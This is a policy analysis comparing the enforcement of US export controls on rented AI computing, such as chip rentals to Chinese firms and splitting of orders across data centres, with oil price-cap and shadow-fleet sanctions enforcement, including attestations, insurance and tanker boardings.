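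In November 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that Aivres, the Californian server maker that used to be Inspur's American arm, had sold 32 server racks holding about 2,300 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips to the Indonesian telecoms company Indosat. Indosat arranged for INF Tech, an AI company in Shanghai, to use them in a data centre in Jakarta. The following month the Financial Times reported that Tencent was using Blackwell chips in Osaka through a Japanese company, Datasection, under an arrangement made through a third party.

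ByteDance's route through Norway was shorter. *China's ByteDance gained access to over 2,000 Nvidia B200 chips* (Morales, 2026) reports that the British company Nscale rented the chips to Spring, a Singapore subsidiary of ByteDance that provided 73% of Nscale's revenue in 2025. Nscale's filings for an American stock market listing did not mention ByteDance directly, and a supporting document described Spring only as a significant customer. At about 36,000 TPP each, 2,000 B200s total six times the threshold in the November rule.

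Nscale's Chinese business was larger than that one contract. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *Nscale has about $3B in compute leasing deals with Chinese firms* (2026), relaying a Financial Times report of 1 December, the deals include one for Tencent to use 6,000 GB300 chips in Indonesia. Even if each chip were no faster than a B200, the 6,000 together would be 18 times the threshold.

Such rentals were legal until 19 November, and BIS was already mapping them in August, according to *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026). Demand then rose as companies came to expect a ban. A week before the rule took effect, Reuters cited people familiar with the matter who said a major Chinese cloud provider had discussed reserving capacity abroad and smaller AI developers were considering approaching large providers in Southeast Asia (*Chinese AI firms rush to secure Nvidia chip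 capacity*, AsiaOne, 2026). Moonshot AI, the Beijing developer of the Kimi models, reportedly looked at European data centres, mainly to run models, but also asked about training clusters (*Chinese AI lab Moonshot reportedly looked at European data centers*, Tom's Hardware).

The economist Alicia Garcia Herrero argues in *ASEAN data center boom hit by US chip controls* (2026) that Chinese firms dominate the chip rental market in Southeast Asia, and she thinks the rule's threshold is low enough to cover almost any AI data centre. An operator that loses its Chinese customers may therefore have few others to replace them, which gives it a strong reason not to ask a reseller many questions.

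These cases are weak evidence of how often tenants hide from providers. Anyone at Nscale who looked up Spring's parent would have found ByteDance, and Indosat apparently knew who its tenant was. The companies had no legal reason to hide the arrangements from their suppliers. Now they do, so a company that would have signed through a subsidiary like Spring in 2025 may use an unrelated front company in 2027.

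A provider can still look for resale in its records. A genuine reseller's chips normally run many small jobs that start and stop at different times, submitted by people with different login keys. Suppose a reseller claims to serve 40 small companies in Malaysia, but all 700 of its chips exchange data with one another and synchronize about once a second for six weeks. Then one customer is almost certainly training one model, and the provider should ask for that customer's name. This check works less well if the hidden tenant runs already trained models, because that can also produce many small independent jobs, like an honest reseller's traffic.

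### Five sites just under the threshold

Scher and Thiergart advise verifiers to assume that a provider's separate customers may all be working for one actor that has split its work among them. The actor could also split the work among several providers.

Suppose a Beijing developer rents 757 H100s from each of five operators in five countries, one fewer per operator than it takes to cross the threshold. It then has 3,785 chips with a combined TPP of about 60 million, five times what the threshold seems to allow. Operators usually rent H100s in servers of eight, so a real customer would probably take 94 servers from each, or 3,760 chips in all.

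In practice, all those chips could not work as one cluster, because chips in a training cluster exchange results about once a second over links far faster than the connections between countries. If they could, they would be able to repeat DeepSeek-V3's final training run in about a month, compared with five months at one site. But a developer could still use the sites to test different designs, produce training data and answer users' requests, which would free its chips in China for the main run. It could also use training methods in which the sites work separately for hundreds of steps before comparing results, though this would somewhat reduce quality or lengthen training.

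The law may not forbid any of this. As Morrison Foerster describes the rule, the threshold adds sites together only if they are linked, and sites run by five unconnected operators are not. If the developer connects its rented machines with its own software, it is unclear whether the data centres become linked, because the definition covers the facilities, not what a tenant does with them. BIS could use the export regulations' general ban on transactions intended to evade them, but it would have to prove intent.

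Several parties could notice part of the pattern:

| Who | What they could notice | What they would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Each operator | A tenant that stops at 94 servers, one short of the limit | The other four contracts |
| Nvidia | How many chips each monitored operator has | The tenants |
| The developer's bank | Five payments of about $1.1 million a month to cloud companies | How many chips each one buys |
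| A broker who arranged the contracts | Everything | Nothing, but it earns a commission |
| BIS | All five contracts, if it asks every operator for records | Any reason to ask |

An operator needs no information about its rivals to look for orders that cluster just below the threshold. An honest customer will sometimes need exactly 94 servers, but if a dozen new customers order that number in the same quarter, the operator should check whether they are connected. A developer splitting its purchase can avoid this check by renting 60 servers at each of eight sites.

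### Why ships' movements are public and customers' are not

AIS is a compulsory safety broadcast that anyone can receive, so sanctions analysts did not need shipowners to agree to share it. Companies built networks of receivers and satellites, which let them sell a single worldwide record of every broadcasting ship. A bank in London can use that record to see that a tanker left one port, met another ship and arrived somewhere else, even though each port dealt with only one stage of the voyage.

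Cloud providers have no such record because their customers have never needed to broadcast anything. Usage data comes from billing, and each provider keeps its own and promises its customers confidentiality. Rival sales teams would also want a list of who rents how much. The shipping trade is just as secretive about its commercial papers. Banks rarely see the contracts behind a cargo they are not financing, and that secrecy makes it possible to relabel oil.

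Heim and Egan, who had helped propose know-your-customer rules for computing, suggested ways around this problem in a submission to BIS, *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)* (2023). They recommended that American providers tell the Commerce Department every six months how much computing customers in each region had contracted. A surge in small orders from China could be an early sign of split purchases. The figures would be easy to produce, but an order from a Chinese buyer's front company in Singapore would be counted as Singaporean.

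Heim and Egan also wanted providers to share the names of customers approaching the threshold. Providers could do this without showing one another their customer lists, using a technique called private set intersection. In a common version, two providers work as follows:

1. Each turns every customer's identity code into a number *h* using the same public formula.
2. The first provider raises each *h* to a secret power *a*, and the second raises each of its own to a secret power *b*. Both keep only the remainder after dividing by an agreed large prime number. They then swap lists.
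3. Each provider raises the numbers it has received to its own secret power.
4. A customer on both lists produces the same result on each, because (*h*ᵃ)ᵇ = (*h*ᵇ)ᵃ. Every other entry looks like a random number.

The five operators would learn only that they shared a customer. But the method needs the same code on every list, so a developer that used five front companies would produce no match. Providers would have to compare details that are harder to change, such as payment accounts and beneficial owners. A dishonest provider could also enter the names of a rival's likely customers to find out which ones the rival had, so someone would have to limit and audit what each provider enters.

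Competition law is an obstacle because rivals who exchange customers' names and volumes can use them to divide up the market or keep prices high. Heim and Egan suggest that one-way reporting from providers to the government would raise fewer concerns. But BIS is a US agency, and many of the relevant operators are in Malaysia, Japan or Norway, where privacy law, contracts or politics may prevent them from sending customers' records to Washington. Company names, chip counts and identity codes are usually enough for the first comparison, so personal data is a smaller problem than it seems.

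Section 314(b) of the USA PATRIOT Act protects American financial institutions from lawsuits when they share information with one another about suspected money laundering or terrorist financing, provided that they register and keep the information secure. Congress could follow this precedent and protect cloud providers that share information about suspected split purchases. Sharing would still be voluntary, and foreign operators wouldn't be covered unless their own governments passed similar laws.

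Sharing also depends on each provider's own detection. Rahman and Tajdari point out that the case for catching split training assumes every provider can recognise training on its own machines. A provider that mistakes its fifth of the job for ordinary use has nothing to report.

### How many alarms would be right

Suppose a provider has 100,000 accounts, of which 50 secretly serve restricted companies. Its software catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the others, which would be very good performance. It finds 45 of the 50 but also flags about 1,000 honest customers, so only about 4% of its alarms are right. If each alarm takes an analyst half a day, the provider needs more than 500 working days to review them all.

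Now suppose the provider examines only its 2,000 largest accounts and all 50 hidden users are among them. The software still finds 45 but flags only about 20 honest customers, so about 70% of its flags are correct. An analyst could review all 65 in under seven weeks. The improvement comes from skipping small accounts, most of which couldn't reach the threshold anyway, rather than from better software.

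| Accounts examined | Hidden users among them | False-alarm rate | Hidden users caught | False alarms | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 50 | 1% | 45 | 1,000 | 4% |
| 2,000 largest | 50 | 1% | 45 | 20 | 70% |
| 2,000 largest | 50 | 3% | 45 | 59 | 43% |
| 2,000 largest | 30 | 1% | 27 | 20 | 58% |

The third row uses roughly the false-alarm rate that Rahman and Tajdari measured for recognising training. Recognising a restricted customer is harder, so the 1% in the other rows may well be optimistic.

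This problem is usually less severe for ship analysts. S&P Global associates about 22% of the world's tankers with the shadow fleet, so software with the same 90% and 1% rates would be right about 96% of the tankers it flagged. Risk scores that work well on tankers would therefore overwhelm a cloud provider with false alarms if it applied them to every account.

Examining only large accounts also gives hidden users a reason to split their orders across smaller ones. In the table's last row, 20 of the 50 hidden users have done so, and none of their accounts is among the 2,000 largest. The provider never examines those 20 and catches 27 of the other 30.

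## Deciding who must do the checking

Governments have mostly left private firms to review these alarms and pay the analysts who do it. OFAC cannot follow every tanker, but a tanker needs an insurer, a bank, a registry and a port, and any of them can turn it away. However, the firms a government can most easily punish often don't know what the ship is doing.

### The firms around a ship

| Firm | What it can see | What it can refuse |
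|---|---|---|
| Insurer | The owner, the rest of the fleet, the AIS history; rarely the price of the cargo | Cover for spills and collisions |
| Bank | Payments and, if it finances the cargo, the contract and bill of lading | Payment or credit |
| Charterer, who hires the ship | The cargo, the route and the shipowner's papers | The hire |
| Broker | Both sides of the deal and usually the rate | Its help in arranging the deal |
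| Classification society | The ship's condition, age and repairs | The certificate that the ship is sound |
| Flag registry | The owner's file and the ship's earlier flags | Registration |
| Port | The ship itself and whatever papers it presents | Entry |

In May 2020 the Treasury, the State Department and the Coast Guard suggested steps for each of these firms in OFAC's *Guidance to Address Illicit Shipping and Sanctions Evasion Practices* (2020). The guidance advises insurers to monitor the AIS signals of ships they cover, reserve the right to cancel coverage if a crew switches AIS off without a safety reason, and warn other insurers after refusing a ship over illicit activity. It advises registries to ask a ship's previous flag state about it before accepting it, and ports to consider turning away ships with a history of manipulating AIS. Oil traders and brokers are advised to treat a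 price far below the market as a warning.

The most unusual suggestion is a "soft lock" on AIS equipment. The crew could still switch the set off in an emergency but couldn't change its data by hand during a voyage, and the classification society would read the log of changes at its annual check. This would catch crude tampering, but it wouldn't stop a crew from feeding the set false GPS positions or an owner from choosing a less careful society.

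OFAC repeats throughout that the guidance imposes no legal requirements. Its April 2025 update on Iranian oil, which concentrated on the shadow fleet and on cargoes that pass through several ship-to-ship transfers, was also only advice. Firms follow the guidance mainly because OFAC's civil penalties rest on strict liability. An American firm that provides services to a blocked ship has broken the law even if it had no reason to suspect anything, and the care it took affects only the size of the penalty. Criminal charges require a wilful violation.

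### Signed statements about the price of oil

Strict liability caused a problem when the G7 countries, the EU and Australia capped the price of Russian crude in December 2022. Norton Rose Fulbright's *The US enforces the Coalition price cap on Russian oil* explains that American firms could no longer provide shipping-related services for crude sold above $60 a barrel. But a shipowner or insurer usually doesn't learn what the cargo cost. Without some protection, they would have risked a penalty on every voyage carrying Russian crude, and the coalition wanted the oil to keep flowing.

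Its solution was the attestation, a signed statement by a business partner that the oil had been sold at or below the cap. In its guidance, OFAC (2023) sorted firms into tiers according to what they could know:

| Tier | Typical firms | Records that protected them |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Oil traders and commodity brokers | Invoices and contracts that show the price |
| 2 | Banks financing a particular cargo, customs brokers | The same documents where practicable, otherwise an attestation |
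| 3 | Shipowners, insurers, flag registries | An attestation from the customer |

A firm that collected and kept these records in good faith had a safe harbour from strict liability, according to Thompson Hine's *OFAC Updates Its Guidance on the Price Caps on Russian Oil* (2024).

Suppose a Russian seller and a trader in Dubai agree on $75 a barrel but write an invoice for $59. The trader hires a Greek tanker and attests to its owner that the price is under the cap. The owner gives the same assurance to its insurer in London. Both attestations are false, but the shipowner and insurer are protected because they relied on them honestly. The seller and trader lied, but they are outside the coalition's jurisdiction.

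In April 2023 OFAC warned that American firms might be unknowingly helping to trade oil from Kozmino, on Russia's Pacific coast, above the price cap because foreign parties had given them incomplete or false documents. By October some Russian oil was selling for more than $80 a barrel, and officials admitted there were gaps in enforcement, according to Lloyd's List Intelligence's *Crackdown on Russian oil price cap breaches begins*. That month the United States sanctioned two tankers, the Yasa Golden Bosphorus and the SCF Primorye, for carrying oil sold above the cap while using American services.

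It is unclear whether the owners of those ships knew the price. JD Supra's *OFAC Imposes First Sanctions* points out that shipowners were Tier 3 firms, which were allowed to rely on attestations. If these owners held valid attestations, the safe harbour did not keep their ships off the list.

Evaders could also stay under the cap on paper without forging anything, by moving part of the price into the shipping bill. Suppose a seller invoices oil at $59 a barrel, and a shipping company it secretly controls charges $25 a barrel for a voyage that normally costs $10. The buyer pays $84 a barrel, and the seller's group effectively gets $74 of that for the oil. A later coalition alert, published by OFAC, listed falsified attestations and opaque shipping costs among the main methods of evasion.

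In December 2023 the price cap coalition tightened its rules to require shipowners, insurers and flag registries to have an attestation for each loading, as Lloyd's List's *Price cap coalition tightens rules as US slaps out fresh Russian sanctions* reported. Until then, one attestation could cover a long period, such as a whole insurance policy. The new rules also required firms to keep itemised records of freight, insurance, customs and port costs, according to Seward & Kissel's *OFAC Tightens Enforcement of Russian Oil Price Cap With Revised Guidance*.

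The itemised costs were the better of the two changes. A dishonest trader who has to sign more often will just sign more false statements. But freight rates are published, so anyone can compare a $25 shipping charge with what other tankers earned on the same route that week. Oil prices are published too, so an insurer that received an attestation of $59 when the market price was $80 had reason to doubt it without seeing an invoice.

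### Trade outside the coalition's reach

WTTL's *Russian Oil Price Cap Rules Tightened* quotes the coalition's stated aim of raising costs for exporters that "need premier services but are unwilling to sell oil under the cap". Exporters could also stop needing those services. In December 2023 the U.S. Treasury (2023) sanctioned a ship manager owned by the Russian government and several obscure traders who had become frequent carriers of Russian oil since the cap began. Such traders had no business in London or New York to lose, so their attestations gave little assurance.

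In 2024 the International Group, the association of mutual ship insurers, told a British parliamentary committee that about 800 tankers had left its clubs because of the price cap on Russian oil. Some honest firms left the trade too. In late 2023 Reuters reported that three large Greek shipping companies had stopped carrying Russian oil, although they could still lawfully carry oil sold under the cap.

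The KSE Institute's tanker counts suggest that mainstream firms take the cap seriously. Between June and August 2026, as the price of Russian crude rose above the cap, the number of tankers with some Western link fell by more than a third, while the number of shadow tankers barely changed. Other things may have changed too, but this is what one would expect if firms within the coalition's reach obeyed the cap and others ignored it.

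### Insurance that may not pay

Insurance seemed the best place to apply pressure. The insurance clubs in the International Group insure roughly 90% of the world's ocean-going tonnage, and because they are mutuals, their member shipowners share the cost of one another's spills. Under a 1992 international convention, a tanker carrying more than 2,000 tonnes of oil must have a certificate proving it is insured against pollution.

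The clubs' exclusion clauses end cover, or release the club from paying, if the ship's trade would expose the club to sanctions. An owner who breaks the cap may therefore be uninsured even though no one has cancelled the policy. This gives the owner a good reason to obey, but the insurer often has no cause to investigate until after an accident, when the oil has already spilled. The convention lets victims claim directly from the insurer named on the certificate, and the insurer cannot use most of the policy's exclusions as a defence, though sanctions can still delay the payment.

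Even Russian policies have included exclusion clauses. In 2024 the Financial Times and the Danish investigative outlet Danwatch reported that Ingosstrakh, a large Russian insurer, had excluded cover for oil sold above the price cap. Owners left the Western clubs mainly to avoid the cap, so such a policy could be void on the voyages they had bought it for.

Other certificates have no insurer behind them. The Norwegian broadcaster NRK and Danwatch found that Ro Marine, which presented itself as a Norwegian insurer, had supplied certificates to shadow-fleet tankers although it had no licence to sell insurance. A port official who checks only that a certificate is on board would accept one of these, as inspectors accepted the papers of ships with stolen identities. The official would have to ask the insurer to confirm the certificate, and then check with a financial regulator that the insurer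 is licensed.

Insurers can keep a ship out of the mainstream market, but they cannot stop it sailing. A tanker with a worthless insurance certificate can still trade as long as one port at each end of the route will accept it.

### The firms around a chip

The compute chain has rough counterparts to shipping's insurers and brokers, but the people who know the customer are further removed from the people who supply the hardware than in shipping.

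| Firm | What it usually knows about the end user | What it can refuse | Its position under the November 2026 rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip maker | The first buyer and, for monitored chips, their location | New chips and support | Due diligence, and a licence if it exports with knowledge |
| Server builder or distributor | The buyer and the delivery address | Servers | The same, if it exports |
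| Lender | Often the customer contracts that secure the loan | Money | No licence duty of its own |
| Data-centre operator | How many chips are in use; the tenant's name, if it sells directly | Space, power and access | Due diligence, and a licence if it begins prohibited service |
| Cloud seller | Accounts and usage, but perhaps only the reseller's name | The account | The same if it owns or runs the data centre; otherwise unclear |
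| Reseller | The name the user gave | Resale | Unclear |

BIS places the due-diligence duty on data centres, chip exporters and foreign foundries (factories that make chips for other companies). If a data centre later takes on restricted customers, the licence duty can fall on its owner or any "other party making the transfer", as well as its operator. It isn't clear whether this includes a reseller that never owns or holds a chip, yet the reseller may be the only firm that has spoken to the tenant.

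The licence duty does not apply to the lender, but other parts of the export regulations do. They forbid anyone to finance, store, transport or service an item knowing that it is involved in a violation. A bank that learns its borrower is renting 1,000 H100s to a Beijing developer without a licence therefore cannot simply keep lending against the chips.

Foundries have had more specific instructions than data centres. In January 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security added due-diligence procedures for foundries and packaging firms after public requests, according to its *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025). A foundry must presume that an advanced logic chip is a restricted AI chip until someone shows otherwise in one of the approved ways. The foundry therefore knows what to do when it is unsure, whereas a data-centre manager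 in Johor cannot tell from the phrase "robust due diligence" whether three days of searching is enough.

A supplier may also be the evader itself. In the Super Micro smuggling case, the accused include the company's co-founder, who allegedly directed the diversion of $2.5 billion of servers through an intermediary in South-East Asia, according to Alvarez & Marsal's *AI Technology Export Enforcement* (2026). A server builder's checks are useless if its own senior managers are organising the shipments.

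**Reports on American buyers.** The exemption of American-headquartered buyers from the new licence for Malaysia and four other countries depends on monthly reports to BIS. Morrison Foerster says the exporter, reexporter or transferor must file them. These firms know who bought the chips and where they went, but not who rents them. The reports should help BIS keep a register of chips in a region where it fears diversion, but they would not by themselves reveal that an exempt American buyer had rented its Malaysian servers to a Chinese developer. BIS could close much of that gap by requiring the American company, as a condition of the exemption, to name its largest tenants and their ultimate parents.

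BIS has also tried to enlist the countries that host data centres by threatening those that tolerate evasion. Malaysia, which has attracted nearly $100 billion in data-centre investment since 2021, said within two days of the rule's release that data centres must comply with the American rules (CNA's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026)). But a government that investigates thoroughly and publishes its findings also gives Washington evidence that evasion took place in its country. BIS would get better information if it said plainly that it would not penalise countries for reporting their own cases.

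### What counts as knowledge

Unlike OFAC's sanctions, the new data-centre control requires a licence only when an exporter or operator has "knowledge", so one without it does not violate the control. Morrison Foerster adds that the test is knowledge at the time of the transaction.

Under the export regulations, a person knows something if they are sure it is true, substantially certain it will happen, or aware of a high probability that it is or will be true. BIS can infer that awareness if the person consciously disregarded known facts or wilfully avoided learning them. The regulations do not put a percentage on "high probability".

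Under BIS's long-standing know-your-customer guidance, a seller may normally take a customer's statements at face value. If a fact suggests an improper end use or end user (a "red flag"), the seller must inquire, and then find an innocent explanation, apply for a licence or drop the deal. BIS also warns sellers not to "self-blind", for instance by telling sales staff to discourage customers from explaining what they want the goods for.

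Suppose a tenant in Johor with 1,000 H100s turns out to be a front for a Beijing developer. The operator's liability depends on the standard:

| What the operator did | If strict liability applied | Under the knowledge test |
|---|---|---|
| Checked the owners, lenders and logins carefully and found nothing | Violation, with a reduced penalty | No licence needed |
| Saw that an unexplained Chinese company paid the bills, and did not ask why | Violation | Probably knowledge, inferred from disregard of a known fact |
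| Told staff not to ask resellers about their tenants | Violation | Probably knowledge, inferred from wilful avoidance |
| Made no checks, and no red flag reached it | Violation | Probably no knowledge, but a breach of the due-diligence duty |

The last row shows a tension in the rule. The older guidance does not require a seller who has seen no red flag to look for one, but the new rule requires data centres to investigate their customers' ownership anyway. It is not yet clear how BIS would punish a data centre that skipped the checks but had no knowledge of a restricted tenant.

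Not all export law depends on what the exporter knew. A federal appeals court accepted in 1993 that the government could impose civil penalties for an unlicensed export without proving that the exporter knew of the violation. The new licence requirement for Malaysia and the four other countries depends on the destination, so an exporter who ships there without a licence or an exemption can be liable whatever it knew. An honest mistake about whether the buyer is headquartered in America would therefore carry more legal risk for the exporter than one about the buyer's tenants.

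Some advisers describe the remote-access duty as stricter than the evidence supports. Alvarez & Marsal, which sells compliance services, warned in April 2026 that organisations face liability for failing to detect unauthorised access as well as for granting it. It cited a case in which three people pleaded guilty to wire fraud conspiracy after letting overseas workers, believed to be North Korean, into American networks on shared credentials. Because those defendants took part in the scheme, the case doesn't show that a provider commits a crime by failing to notice such a scheme.

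### Wilful ignorance and blanket refusal

The knowledge test discourages operators from asking resellers for their tenants' names. The answer may oblige an operator to apply for a licence or lose the income, and doing neither is a legal risk. An operator that never asks can say that it didn't know. Deliberate avoidance counts as knowledge in law, but BIS has to prove that it was deliberate, which usually takes an e-mail or a witness.

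Strict liability removes that excuse but encourages firms to refuse whole groups of customers. Suppose a proper ownership check costs $5,000, and a small Malaysian company spends $10,000 a year on computing, of which $2,000 is profit for the provider. The provider would lose money if it ran the check and risk a penalty if it didn't, so it would sensibly refuse the company and every other small customer in Malaysia. Banks have cut off whole countries for similar reasons.

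This problem nearly disappears for large customers. A tenant with 758 H100s pays about $13 million a year, so a $5,000 check would take about 0.04% of that revenue and a $100,000 check less than 1%. A stricter standard would therefore do little harm if BIS applied it only to tenants near or above the threshold and left smaller customers under the knowledge test. A buyer could still hide a large purchase by splitting it among small accounts, but an operator should be held responsible for that only if it ignored signs that the accounts were connected.

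BIS could soften a stricter standard with a safe harbour, as the price-cap coalition did. The cap's record suggests that a tenant's signed statement about its headquarters should not be enough to qualify. Operators should also have to keep evidence that others can check, such as register extracts tracing ownership to the ultimate parent, records of where payments came from, and usage logs. Resellers should have to supply the same evidence for each large tenant. Otherwise the operator, like the London insurer, would be relying in good faith on a statement that had passed through several intermediaries.

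### Whether chip suppliers can replace the insurers

No insurers cover the world's computing the way the protection and indemnity clubs cover its ships, but the supply of the best chips is far more concentrated than the supply of tankers. There are thousands of tankers, and anyone with enough money can buy an old one. Nvidia sells most of the world's AI chips, and one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes nearly all of the most advanced ones, including those designed by Nvidia's main American rivals.

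Concentration helps most with evaders who try to leave the system. The tankers that left the Western insurance clubs needed only a cheaper certificate, and an old ship can keep earning money for years. A data centre that loses access to Nvidia can also keep using the chips it has, but they lose value quickly as better ones appear and customers want those instead. It could turn to Chinese suppliers such as Huawei, but they have struggled to make enough advanced chips for China itself. Cutting off a data centre's chip supply therefore takes effect more slowly than cancelling a ship's insurance, but is harder to escape in the end.

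But Washington does not always use this bottleneck. Kenyon reports that approvals for Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026 covered nearly 900,000 advanced Nvidia and AMD chips. These chips may not all have been delivered, but the number approved is more than a thousand times the number of H100s that a data centre can rent to restricted companies without a licence.

Chip suppliers are also worse placed than insurers to do the checking. An insurer's contract with a shipowner usually comes up for renewal every February, so the insurer can ask new questions each year and refuse to renew. A chip supplier sells the hardware once and can ask again only when the customer wants more chips, software or support. Nvidia's tracking tool will show it where some chips are, but not who is renting them. Nvidia could require tenant lists by contract, but operators would be reluctant to give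 their customers' names to a supplier with its own cloud interests. Sending the lists to an independent auditor, who would report only the restricted tenants to BIS, would avoid that problem.

Their incentives differ even more. An insurance club earns a modest annual premium from a tanker and may face a claim of up to $1 billion, so it has its own reasons to learn about the ship. A chip maker that sells 1,000 H100s at around $30,000 each receives $30 million straight away. It loses nothing if the eventual tenant is a restricted company, unless the government can show that it knew or the scandal costs it future sales.

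Lenders are the closest thing to an insurer in this chain. Operators usually borrow against their chips and customer contracts to build a large data centre, so the lender reads those contracts before it lends and has money at risk for years afterwards. If BIS cuts the operator off from new chips, the lender may not get its money back. It could therefore require the operator to disclose every large tenant's ultimate parent, and treat a false answer as a default. This would not work when the lender is Chinese or belongs to the same group as the tenant, so the operator's chip supplier should also check its lenders.

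## Acting on a violation and measuring the effect

Private firms can turn away a suspicious ship or customer, but only a government can punish one. Western governments have tried a range of measures against tankers. The harsher ones cost more and need a firmer legal basis.

The mildest measure is a letter. Reuters reported that OFAC wrote to about 30 ship managers in November 2023 about roughly 100 vessels it suspected of breaking the oil price cap. Letters cost almost nothing to send, and they work on firms that could lose access to Western banks.

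Designation usually comes next. An EU listing closes EU ports to the ship and forbids European firms to insure or supply it. The UN Security Council can bar a ship from ports worldwide, as it did with the Kingsway, but Russia can veto such a measure.

A flag state can also strike a ship off its register, as Gambia did to 72 tankers in November 2025 over fraudulent certificates. This alone is a small loss because the owner can buy another flag, but a ship without a genuine flag has no government to object when a foreign navy boards it. Many shadow tankers have since moved to Russia's register, probably sooner because of the pressure on small registries.

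### What the boardings rested on

The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea allows a warship to board a ship suspected of having no nationality, but does not clearly allow it to seize the ship. Governments generally rely on their own law for seizures.

| Ship | Boarded by | Ground | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skipper | US, 10 December 2025 | American court warrant; false flag | Taken to Texas with its oil |
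| Bella 1 (Marinera) | US, 7 January 2026 | American court warrant; no valid flag, in Washington's view | Seized; Russia protested |
| Grinch | France, 22 January 2026 | Suspected false flag | Released after about three weeks and a payment of several million euros |
| Smyrtos | UK, 14 June 2026 | Probably British sanctions law | Still at anchor in December |
| South Star, Toa Payoh, Sun | EU, July and August 2026 | Flag checks | Toa Payoh boarded only briefly |
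| Soufia1 | EU, reported in December 2026 | Flag check; no nationality found | Released |

The warrant for the Skipper relied on a law that allows the US government to confiscate property linked to terrorism. OFAC had listed the ship in 2022 for its part in a network that OFAC said financed Hezbollah and Iran's Revolutionary Guards. That law would not cover a tanker whose only offence is carrying Russian oil above the price cap, so the case is a weak precedent for most of the shadow fleet.

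The case of the Bella 1, which took its Russian flag during the chase, is more contentious. Washington considered the ship stateless when the Coast Guard first tried to board it in December. The convention forbids a ship to change flags during a voyage except in a real transfer of ownership or change of registry. Both governments can use that exception to argue their case.

European navies have mostly boarded tankers to check their flags. The South Star was suspected of flying a false flag (Schuler, 2026, *EU Naval Force Boards Sanctioned Russian Shadow Fleet Tanker*), and the Toa Payoh was falsely flagged, according to The Maritime Executive's *Italian Forces Board Falsely-Flagged Shadow Fleet Tanker* (2026). By the end of August, the EU had boarded six suspected shadow-fleet tankers in a few months (Schuler, 2026, *EU Forces Board Sixth Suspected Russian Shadow Fleet Tanker*). By comparison,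 176 shadow tankers carried Russian oil in June alone.

The Soufia1 case shows the limit of this approach. EU forces boarded the tanker in the Arabian Sea and confirmed that it was stateless, but then released it, according to gCaptain's *EU Releases Stateless Shadow Fleet Tanker Following Landmark Indian Ocean Boarding* (2026).

Keeping a seized tanker is expensive because someone has to guard it and prevent leaks. *UK Royal Marines Seize Russian-Controlled Tanker in English Channel Raid* (FleetLeaks, 2026) reports that Royal Marines took the Smyrtos in six hours, with two helicopters, a frigate, a minehunter and a patrol aircraft. Britain's 2018 sanctions act provides powers to stop ships, but the Smyrtos flew Cameroon's flag, and if that registration was genuine, boarding it on the high seas would normally have needed Cameroon's consent. More than five months later, the tanker was still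 anchored off southern England with over 113,000 tonnes of Russian oil aboard, according to *UK-Seized Shadow Fleet Tanker Still Laden With Russian Oil* (Schuler, 2026). That is more than 800,000 barrels, worth about $50 million at August's price.

### What listing does to a tanker

US sanctions listings seem to disrupt tankers more than EU ones. In January 2024 Bloomberg found that about half of the 50 tankers OFAC had listed since the previous October had not loaded a cargo since, while 72% of the tankers on the EU's list had loaded in Russia again. The two figures are not quite comparable, because a tanker that sat idle for three months and then resumed loading would count as a success in Bloomberg's snapshot and a failure in the EU figure.

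There is still good reason to expect US listings to have more effect than EU ones, because OFAC can threaten foreign banks and refiners that deal with a listed ship, while the EU mainly withdraws ports and services that shadow tankers already do without. In January 2025 the company that runs the ports of Shandong, where many of China's independent refineries are, told terminals to turn away tankers on the US list, an effect no European list has had on a Chinese port. Days later OFAC listed about 180 more ships.

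It is harder to measure how quickly sellers replace listed ships. The EU's list has grown from 27 ships in June 2024 to 596, more than three times the number of shadow tankers that load Russian oil in a month, yet the number loading has barely changed. Owners have bought more old tankers, but many of the apparent replacements are listed ships that never stopped carrying Russian oil.

*Charting the Uncharted* (2025), by Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues, gives the broadest account of the hidden trade. It uses machine learning to group tankers by behaviour and estimates how much crude they carried with AIS off. Jung cites its best-known result, that such ships carry around two fifths of recorded seaborne crude.

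That share is hard to accept as a measure of sanctioned oil. The world ships roughly 40 million barrels of crude a day, so two fifths would be 16 million, more than twice what Russia, Iran and Venezuela together export by sea. The paper's estimate of 7.8 million tonnes a month from 2017 to 2023 is more believable. That is about 1.9 million barrels a day, nearer 5% of the world total. Both figures can be right only if the recorded exports used to calculate the percentage cover a small part of the trade. The paper's conclusion that hidden shipments offset the recorded fall in exports depends on the tonnage, not the share.

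Jung's radar measure of port activity, which is not limited to oil, gives a compatible result. After February 2022, activity rose in every Russian sea basin, including the western ones, where it should have fallen sharply if sanctions had stopped the trade. Only the Far East rose faster than Russian ports as a whole.

The KSE Institute's latest count, around 5.4 million barrels a day of exports, is consistent with this. Some exports have surely been lost, but Ukraine has also been bombing refineries and ports, so nobody can attribute the whole loss to sanctions.

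### Why a discount hurts Russia more than a lost cargo

Economists had doubts about stopping Russian oil exports even before the price cap began. *Quantity restrictions and price discounts on Russian oil* (Wachtmeister, Gars and Spiro, 2022) modelled two sanctions, one that cut Russia's exports by 20% and one that forced it to sell all its oil at 20% below the world price.

Cutting supply raises the price of the remaining oil. The model assumes that in the short run other producers cannot pump more and a 10% price rise reduces world demand by only 1.25%. Russia exports 7.5 million barrels a day out of a world supply of 99 million, so cutting its exports by a fifth removes 1.5% of the total. By the paper's formula, this raises the price by about 13%. Russia then sells 80% as much oil at 113% of the old price and keeps about 90% of its revenue. It also saves the cost of pumping from its most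 expensive fields.

| Sanction | Russia's loss per day, first year | Loss per day, later |
|---|---|---|
| 20% less oil exported | $62 million | $100 million |
| 20% discount on all of it | $152 million | $152 million |

The paper's abstract gives the first figure as $62 million and its results section gives it as $57 million, a difference too small to matter here. A discount costs more because it applies to every barrel and Russia keeps pumping. In the short run its fields stay profitable until the discount reaches about 75%, so supply does not drop and push up the world price.

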